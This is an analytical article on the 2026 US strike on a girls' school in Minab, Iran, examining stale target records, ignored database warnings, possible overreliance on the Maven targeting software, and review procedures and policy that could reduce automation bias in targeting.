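| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound | The compound is listed as military |
| 2016 | A fence divides them, and the school has its own entrance | No change |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | No change |
| 2019 | The school is in use | An analyst notes the changes in a separate tool |
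| December 2025 | People are playing in the yard | The target record is still out of date |
| February 2026 | Classes continue until the war begins | Databases warn that information on Iranian targets needs updating |

Most of the satellite evidence comes from CNN. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, summarized CNN's report in detail in an article by 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. The description of the 2018 image comes from Bloomberg through a partisan newsletter, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Bloomberg dates the completed walls and entrances to 2017 at the latest, which fits CNN's account.

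The analyst's note was the most important missed opportunity. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarized in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a slightly different account from one of CNN's sources, who said a separate surveillance tool detected the changes. Both accounts probably describe the same event. If the tool found the changes by itself, software detected the school years before the strike, and the Pentagon failed to transfer the finding from one system to the other.

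The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The same problem existed for Syria in the mid-2010s, when some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

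People had other chances to correct the record. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Senator Tim Kaine likewise wrote in a July 2026 letter that after the analyst raised concerns, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

These repeated reviews are more troubling than the lost note, which could have been bad luck. Several reviews failed to correct the entry after satellite images showed a playground. If each reviewer compared the entry with the same old record, the later reviews added almost nothing to the first. They may have done harm by making the entry look well established.

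The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder, which would date it to about 2019. If so, old imagery can't fully explain the mistake, because the football pitch and painted walls had been visible for at least a year by then, and a careful imagery analyst would probably have recognised a school. CNN's sources say the information was about a decade old. Both reports could be right if the written record was older than the image.

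### From the warnings to the strike

In *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, an article carried by Reader Supported News, a former senior defense official explained that specialist analysts designate targets years in advance. A building in the database might not be reviewed again until someone considers striking it, which made the checks in early 2026 especially important for Minab.

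In the weeks before the war, officials added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. It is unclear whether the Minab school was among them. Pentagon leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly. Staff did not have time to update everything, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile equipment that posed the most immediate threat to American forces. 袁 reports that many lower-priority targets, including Minab, still had old information when the war began.

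That order of work was reasonable because a launcher can move overnight and kill American troops the next day, whereas a naval building will still be there next month. But a building's use can change, as this one's had, and nobody is likely to notice unless they look again.

Both the MIDB and MARS databases showed that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Common Dreams quotes CNN's report that commanders had received messages saying the targets "needed to be re-vetted". Three people told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two of them said the reason was "expediency".

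How much a commander should have learned about the school from the warnings depends on how many other targets carried them, and that number isn't public. If nearly every Iranian target had the same warning, it wouldn't have singled out the school. It would still have been a good reason to slow down, but a staff with a deadline might easily have treated it as routine.

Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also asked the intelligence agencies to vet them. That step is optional, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a new campaign.

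Bloomberg reported that Maven then recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). "Recommended" could mean that the software found the site by itself, or that it selected or ranked an entry already in the database. The second is much more likely, since the military had listed the compound for years. Senior commanders approved the strikes, but their names and the time they spent on Minab are not public.

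On the morning of February 28, the school learned that war had begun and told parents to collect their children. Many parents said they had 30 minutes or less to do so. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said the first missile hit at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026). An Iranian news site reported that the first hit at 11:20. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit there too. Some reports mention a third strike.

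Airwars has the most detailed count of the dead because its researchers identified victims by name and rebuilt family trees to link siblings and parents.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | 123, all aged 13 or younger |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including a six-month-old fetus | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported | 182 | 168 |

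The prosecutor's figure replaced an earlier Iranian total of 168 dead. The state media figure of 168 children is therefore probably that total, which later reports mistook for the number of children. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission also counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Airwars lists at least 95 people wounded.

### What has emerged from the Pentagon's inquiry

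Hürriyet Daily News reported that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that by March 11 a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation. The Washington Post (2026) spoke to more than a dozen people and attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error.

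The inquiry's report reached Central Command in April, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN). As of June, the United States had officially conceded only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base. Lawmakers demanded the report's release in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Trump told Fox News that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." The report was still unpublished in late October.

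By early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the last of the three stages of assessment that normally follow a notable strike. In the first two, analysts determine whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. They had finished these within a week, and the results pointed to American responsibility. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency typically reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

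CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They said Central Command had also restricted access to the interviews with people involved, although commanders still striking Iran could have learned from them. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to supersede the third stage, and that the delay came from failures that went back years. The explanation for the delay is plausible, since the site's record had been wrong for a decade, but it doesn't explain why people still choosing targets couldn't read the interviews.

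The fullest account of the findings comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the inquiry and published its report in September 2026. Erfan's summary lists three main failures:

- The intelligence was out of date, including the satellite imagery.
- The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed Minab before the strike.
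- Personnel relied too heavily on AI while working very fast. Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes, and some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It raised no such warning about Minab.

Some senior officers had opposed the staff cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked top commanders about cutting the civilian-protection programme shortly after taking office in 2025, and they advised keeping it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Bryant, a targeting specialist and former adviser to the programme, told ProPublica that after Minab he wondered what the programme might have prevented.

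A full team might have caught the school, but it couldn't have examined every target closely at the pace of the first day. One person working for 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Ten people dividing the targets among them would have had about 14 minutes for each. The team would have been most useful before the war, when it could have searched old records for schools and clinics near military sites.

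Later accounts repeat Bloomberg's findings and sometimes exaggerate them. In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, and the headline of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, presents Palantir's software as the origin of the strike. Both articles' own summaries make the much weaker claim that investigators found overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with bad intelligence and old images.

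The main accounts may also share sources. The Decoder attributes its account of the 2019 note to the Los Angeles Times but mentions that the Defense Intelligence Agency had responded to Bloomberg, so the newspaper may have been republishing Bloomberg's reporting. CNN's reporting adds separate evidence on the ignored warnings. Anonymous officials told several outlets that old intelligence led to the strike, so that part is fairly secure. The finding about overreliance on AI comes from Bloomberg's sources, and only the unpublished report could show how much weight investigators gave it.

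### Did reviewers trust Maven, or was the record to blame?

The accounts of Minab support two explanations. One is that reviewers trusted Maven's recommendation and checked it less carefully than they would a colleague's. The other is that the stale record would have misled them even without AI.

Bloomberg's report is the best evidence of overtrust. If staff didn't check the age of the intelligence because they expected Maven to do it, they made an omission error, relying on the absence of a warning as Skitka's students did. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a feature that looks for such deficiencies.

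Palantir's reply could be accurate even if staff trusted Maven too much, because software can work as designed while its users believe it does more. If Maven had no check for stale records, staff were relying on a safeguard that didn't exist. Their superiors, the people who trained them and the company could all share responsibility for the belief that it did.

One reason to blame the record is that the mistake had been in the database for about a decade, and people had revalidated the site more than once. Outdated databases also failed to prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, years before Maven existed. Former military officials and others familiar with the Iran operation told Semafor that people, not AI, were at fault, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Lawfare argues that the real problem is the Pentagon's "deeply flawed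 decision-making process for target selection", whether or not it involves AI.

Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, held the command responsible, telling the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He described targeting as a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. A shortage of skilled targeting staff would make an incorrect target record harder to catch, and might make people more willing to rely on software.

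Several other arguments about AI's part in the strike don't settle the matter:

- David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human made the final decision. That is very likely true, but it doesn't rule out overreliance on Maven.
- Reports disagree about Claude, the Anthropic model inside the Maven Smart System. The Decoder relays earlier reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in target selection. Neither claim shows how closely people checked this target.
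- Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, connects Minab to the dangers of automatic targeting. A copy in Air Force Times cites Bloomberg's old accuracy figures for Maven and for people, but those are for recognising objects. At Minab, the mistake was about what a building was used for, and none of the accounts blames it on a false detection.

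Haste explains the ignored warnings better than misleading records or trust in a machine. Users were warned to update the records, so commanders who saw the warnings took a known risk and were not simply misled. They also were not deferring to a machine, since they overrode an alert from their own databases.

CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts, one of warnings in databases and the other of no warnings from Maven, can both be true if the warnings didn't carry over into Maven. In that case, a staff officer looking at Maven might have seen nothing wrong with the target while a senior commander knew that the data was old. If the warnings did appear in Maven, staff who expected it to flag stale data missed or ignored them. The New Arab places the alerts inside the Pentagon's "target-development platform" but doesn't establish whether staff saw them in Maven.

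Investigators with access to the logs and the target files could test the two explanations.

| Evidence | If reviewers trusted Maven too much | If the record would have misled anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers get the same file with and without Maven's recommendation | More approve it with the recommendation | About the same number approve it either way |
| Targets that staff chose by hand from the same database | Fewer out-of-date sites get through | Just as many get through |
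| What reviewers opened in February 2026 | Maven's summary, but not the full record | The full record, which described a military site |
| Revalidations before staff used Maven | Reviewers more often questioned such sites | Reviewers passed such sites just as readily |

The public evidence better supports a stale record than overtrust in Maven as the reason the school became a target. Repeated human reviews had already failed to remove it. Overtrust in Maven may explain why some staff weren't worried about the age of the data, but it can't explain why commanders went ahead after receiving a warning.

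The Maven Smart System could also have contributed by making such a long target list possible on the first day, even if no one trusted it too much. In a smaller campaign, staff might have had time to update the lower-priority records, or might have left Minab off the list. Senior US officials said the system helped identify top-priority targets, according to the Arms Control Association. But The New York Times reported that the IRGC's navy was a top target of the campaign, so planners might have struck its base on the first day even with a much shorter list. Their ranking of targets would help settle this.

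Investigators may learn the most by finding out whether anyone opened a recent image of the site before approving the strike. A satellite had photographed people playing in the yard two months earlier. If a reviewer saw that picture and still approved the target, old information wasn't the main problem, and investigators should ask whether the reviewer disregarded the picture because Maven had recommended the target or because the site had long been on the list. If nobody opened it, they need to find out whether staff thought Maven had already checked, had orders to move on, or ran out of time.

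## Procedures and rules that could make review effective

An imagery analyst looking at a recent picture of the Minab site, without seeing the database entry, would probably have recognised a school. Commanders could require an analyst to examine a recent image in this way before any planned strike on a building. They could also adopt several other checks, each meant to correct a different fault in review. Published tests of these checks on people who approve real targets are very hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on other groups and from strikes that went wrong.

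### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the label "launcher" may start to see a launcher. To prevent this, the software can show the box around an object but hide the label and score until the analyst has named the object. The software still finds the objects, and staff get a record of how often its label changed an analyst's mind. In target review, staff could likewise ask an analyst what a building is for before showing the target record.

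The evidence for having reviewers answer before they see the machine's advice is mixed. The West Point cadets and Holbrook and colleagues' students all answered first, but only the cadets, who still had something to examine, mostly resisted wrong advice. Answering first is therefore most likely to help when the picture can settle the question, so it suits "Is this a school?" better than "Are there missile parts inside?"

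If each unaided answer takes five minutes, 1,000 targets take about 83 hours, or a little over ten analysts working an eight-hour shift.

### A second reader

A second reader can catch the first one's lapses, but only if the two work separately. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, pairs made as many errors as people working alone.

If two careful reviewers each accept 10 percent of false detections and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1 percent. If half of the false detections are good decoys that fool each reviewer 20 percent of the time, and the rest fool nobody, both will accept 2 percent, which is still a large improvement. But letting either reviewer reject a detection also raises the share of real launchers they lose from 5 percent to almost 10.

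Rereading all 288 detections in the earlier example, at ten minutes each, would add 48 hours. Rereading only the 105 or so that the first reviewer accepted would add less than 18. But the second reader would know that a colleague had accepted them all, so the staff should mix in some that the first reviewer rejected.

### Dates, sources and corrections that block a target

Old evidence needs a different remedy, which is to show reviewers the date of the latest image and the source of each claim. Both take seconds to read, and a reviewer who sees that the latest image is from 2019 has an obvious reason to ask for a new one.

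The screen should show when someone last confirmed the building's function from new evidence, as well as when the record was last reviewed. Officials revalidated the Minab site several times without correcting its record, so a "last reviewed" date alone would have made the record look current. If an informant's report and a database entry both go back to one intercepted call, the reviewer should see them as a single source.

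There is little evidence that dates and warnings change decisions under pressure, and the database warnings before Minab reportedly did not stop senior commanders.

A stronger measure is to let an analyst's correction block the target. If an analyst recorded that a fence now divides the site and that one side has a football pitch, the system would put the target on hold. Nobody could add it to a strike list until a named person had examined the new evidence and confirmed, changed or removed the entry. This would address the most direct failure at Minab. Analysts had noticed the changes, but their finding never reached the main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), an article based largely on Bloomberg's reconstruction. One case is thin evidence for a general rule, but a working hold would very likely have helped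 there.

A hold would change US practice, because under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine a commander may attack a target that the intelligence agencies have voted against. A commander who bypassed a warning to save time might lift a hold for the same reason, so the power to lift it should belong to someone who isn't waiting to attack the target. Analysts would sometimes be wrong. If they put holds on 50 of 1,000 targets and each took two hours to resolve, the staff would spend 100 hours on them.

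### Planting known errors

None of these procedures shows whether reviewers catch mistakes. The staff can measure that by adding false targets to the review stream without telling reviewers which ones they are. Airports test screeners in a similar way with simulated explosives.

Suppose the staff plant 100 false targets, and reviewers reject 70 and miss the other 30. Their measured detection rate is 70 percent, but with only 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 78 percent.

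Reviewers who reject 70 of 100 false targets might reject 70 percent of all targets, so the staff also need to include targets they know to be sound. Rejecting only five of 100 sound targets would then be a good result, while rejecting 65 would mean the reviewers had done little better than chance.

The score also doesn't measure how many real errors are in the stream. To estimate that, investigators have to check the rejected targets that weren't planted. Suppose they confirm that 35 of those were wrong. If reviewers catch real errors at the same 70 percent rate as planted ones, there were 50 real errors, and reviewers missed 15.

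That estimate depends heavily on whether the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones:

| Share of real errors that reviewers catch | Real errors in the stream | Real errors approved |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, the same as planted errors | 50 | 15 |
| 50% | 70 | 35 |
| 31% | 113 | 78 |

The last row uses the rate at which participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. They caught 82 percent of misspelled or invented digits. At those two rates, a test with 76 obvious errors and 24 difficult ones would also produce about 70 rejections. If the real mistakes are mostly like the one at Minab, where the coordinates were right but the building's function had changed, a score of 70 would overstate how well reviewers catch them. The staff should report results separately for each kind of error and draw the difficult errors from past failures.

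Planting wrong targets may also improve the review itself. Wrong targets are presumably rare, and people tend to miss rare things. If 50 of 1,000 real targets are wrong, adding 100 planted errors raises the share of wrong targets from 5 percent to about 14. That should help reviewers find the errors among the real targets, as planted targets did in Becker and colleagues' experiment. But a score from a period with many planted errors may overstate how well reviewers do in weeks without any, so the staff would have to keep planting them.

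Reviewing 100 planted targets at ten minutes each takes almost 17 hours. A more serious problem is that the 30 that reviewers accept look like approved targets and could be attacked. Software must remove each planted target as soon as the reviewer has decided, before it can reach anyone with a weapon. A cautious staff would first try this in exercises, although people may check more carefully when they know that no strike will follow.

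### Auditing what nobody struck

Planted errors only test how reviewers handle the cases they see. An audit can also look for algorithm aversion in the recommendations they rejected and for omission errors in the parts of an image that the software left unmarked.

The first kind of audit is practical. In the launcher example, the careful reviewer rejected about 183 detections, of which four or five were real launchers. A fresh ten-minute look at each rejected detection would take about 30 hours in total.

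Finding what the software missed takes much longer, since ten launchers were scattered among 9,712 unmarked vehicles. An auditor who examined 500 of those at random would spend 83 hours and have about a 59 percent chance of finding none of the launchers. Auditors can improve their odds by concentrating on vehicles that scored just below the threshold. They would still need some random checks, because the software may give a launcher under a net a score close to zero.

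Approved targets also need random audits, before a strike where possible. Armed forces tend to investigate after a disaster is already in the news. Rebecca Crootof, writing in Lawfare, notes that the United States called its 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, a "tragic incident", and the 2021 Kabul strike a "tragic mistake". Investigating only such cases can explain how an error happened, but not how common it is.

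### Limits on reviews per hour

A limit on how many targets each person may review in an hour would keep reviewers from being rushed into 20-second checks on busy days. At six an hour, or ten minutes each, a staff of 20 could review 120 targets an hour, far below the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Meeting that goal at the same pace would take 167 people.

The pace of the war in Iran was slower, averaging about 14 targets an hour. Fourteen or 15 reviewers on duty at a time could have given each target a full hour. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed 42 reviewers at a time, or 125 over three shifts. Rejected proposals and second readings would require more reviewers, and the hour covers only one stage of the process. Even so, these numbers are modest for a command fighting a major war.

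A limit gives reviewers time but doesn't ensure that they have good evidence or use the time well. They may achieve less in an hour with a one-line summary than in ten minutes with a recent image. They could also open a file, wait for the time to pass and approve it, but planted errors would reveal this.

### What changed after Minab

Palantir and the military have revised the Maven Smart System in dozens of ways since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September 2026 summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source intelligence on civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

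According to The Decoder, some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could alert a person when a "naval building" appears there as something else. Software can repeat that comparison for thousands of targets every night without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. It needs secure computing power, which a senior official at the September conference that Harper covered called one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges.

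Two of the old weaknesses remain. The system can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person still has to make the correction there. It also can't remove a target, according to Pentagon officials. That leaves the decision with a commander, who can bypass the system's flags as commanders bypassed warnings before Minab. The Yeshiva World's summary gives no figures for how many bad records the new checks catch.

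### A machine that checks the machine

Before Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence and were reassured when it flagged nothing. Now that the software does check for problems, staff will find the absence of a warning more reassuring.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have out-of-date records, and reviewers working without automated checks find 12 of them. An automated checker is then introduced and flags some of the 20. Reviewers handle every flag correctly, but they may or may not keep examining unflagged targets as carefully as before.

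| | Bad records missed if reviewers still examine unflagged targets | Bad records missed if they stop |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 8 | Not applicable |
| Checker catches 80% | About 2 | 4 |
| Checker catches 40% | About 5 | 12 |

A checker that finds more than reviewers find by themselves, 60 percent in this example, helps even if they rely on it completely. One that finds less helps only if they keep looking for themselves. A staff can't tell which kind it has without measuring both the checker's rate and the reviewers' unaided rate.

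Reviewers may also ignore correct flags. If the better checker wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 sound records, 16 of its 65 flags will be correct. That precision of 25 percent is slightly lower than that of the airport detector whose users ignored about half of its true alarms on hard-to-see explosives.

If the checker reads the same old database entry as the software that recommended the target, its agreement adds almost nothing. A new satellite image or a public map provides a much better test. When the software assesses whether a building is civilian, rather than only flagging a conflict, it suggests an answer to one of the main legal questions. Reviewers should give their own answer first, for the same reason that analysts should name an object before they see its label.

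### What Pentagon policy requires

The Pentagon's best-known rule on AI in warfare is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version issued in January 2023 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. Most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding.

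The Pentagon's directive allows weapons that pass its reviews to choose their own targets. This is looser than the policy Defense One described in March 2026, which still required people to select all targets.

Critics object that the directive governs weapons, while much of AI's influence now comes earlier, when targets are chosen. If Maven recommends a warehouse and a pilot bombs it with an ordinary guided bomb, no autonomous weapon is involved. The directive recognises that a weapon system may find, rank and point out targets for an operator, but it classes such a system as semi-autonomous as long as a person selects the target, and exempts it from the senior reviews. So if Maven counted as part of a weapon, an officer's approval would still keep it out of the strictest process, even if the approval took only 20 seconds.

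The gap is real, but extending the directive to all decision-support software would also cover programs that handle ammunition orders and flight schedules. A narrower extension would apply only to software that proposes or ranks targets. It could require developers to test people and software together, with planted errors, before the military uses the software in a campaign. Defense One argues that Minab showed Maven advancing targets faster than people could validate each step, a problem that testing the software alone would not reveal.

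### International commitments

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, addresses the problem more directly. Under its training provision, people who use military AI or approve its use should understand what the systems can and can't do, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision is broad enough to include a commander reading a list of recommended targets.

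Skitka's follow-up experiment gives some support for this kind of training. But the declaration isn't legally binding and sets no standard for deciding whether training has worked. Testing the same reviewers before and after a course, on both false and sound targets, would show whether they had become better at telling the two apart or just more suspicious.

The United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) concern lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. A group of government experts worked on possible rules there for three years. A draft from the group, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, included measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", along with realistic testing and training for operators and commanders.

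The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the report contained elements of a future instrument but left that instrument's legal nature open. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't reflect all the progress but was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

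States did not agree to those negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority at the CCW's review conference in November initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and on November 21 states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain unsettled. Løvold, who supports a treaty, says this gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules in that forum.

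As of December 2026, the UN talks have produced no binding duty to prevent automation bias. Even a treaty based on the draft might miss most of the cases in Gaza and Iran, because people formally approved those targets. Automation bias is a problem mainly where someone is supposed to check the machine, and rules that cover only weapons acting without a person would not apply to many of those checks.

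### The objection from speed

Every procedure here takes time, and delays can get people killed. A launcher may fire or drive away while a second reader checks the image. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said AI had made crews safer by cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

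That is a good argument for fast warnings but a weaker one for fast approval of strikes. A pilot who turns away from a nonexistent threat loses some fuel and time, while a strike on a nonexistent target can kill a family. Brennan also wants analysts to know when to question the machine.

Whether extra review saves lives depends on the target. Suppose another half-hour removes five wrong targets from a list of 100, and each of those strikes would have killed four civilians. The delay saves 20 lives. If it also allows ten launchers to fire, and each attack kills one person, the delay costs ten. If each attack kills three, it costs 30, and the faster process would have been better. (These numbers are invented, and the law doesn't reduce the decision to a sum like this.)

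The objection is therefore strongest when troops are under attack, or when a launcher is about to fire or disappear. Equipment that is unmistakably military also needs less checking. The objection also has some force at the start of a war, when surprise matters. For example, a leader who hears that war has begun can hide. Strikes in the first 24 hours of the Iran war killed the country's supreme leader, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

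That argument carries little weight when the target is a building that has been in the database for years. Staff can do much of the checking before the war, then check again shortly before the strike. If they run out of time, they can leave the less important buildings for the second day.

The outcome of the war in Iran weakens the argument that hitting so many targets at once justifies less review because it shortens a war and so saves lives overall. Admiral Cooper said that US forces achieved their military objectives in less than forty days, but almost nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The outcome doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have done as well.

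A workable rule could let commanders skip the slower checks to protect people from an immediate attack, provided they record the threat and their reason. Auditors could then examine a sample of those records to find out whether commanders were also using the exception for targets that posed no immediate threat, such as warehouses.
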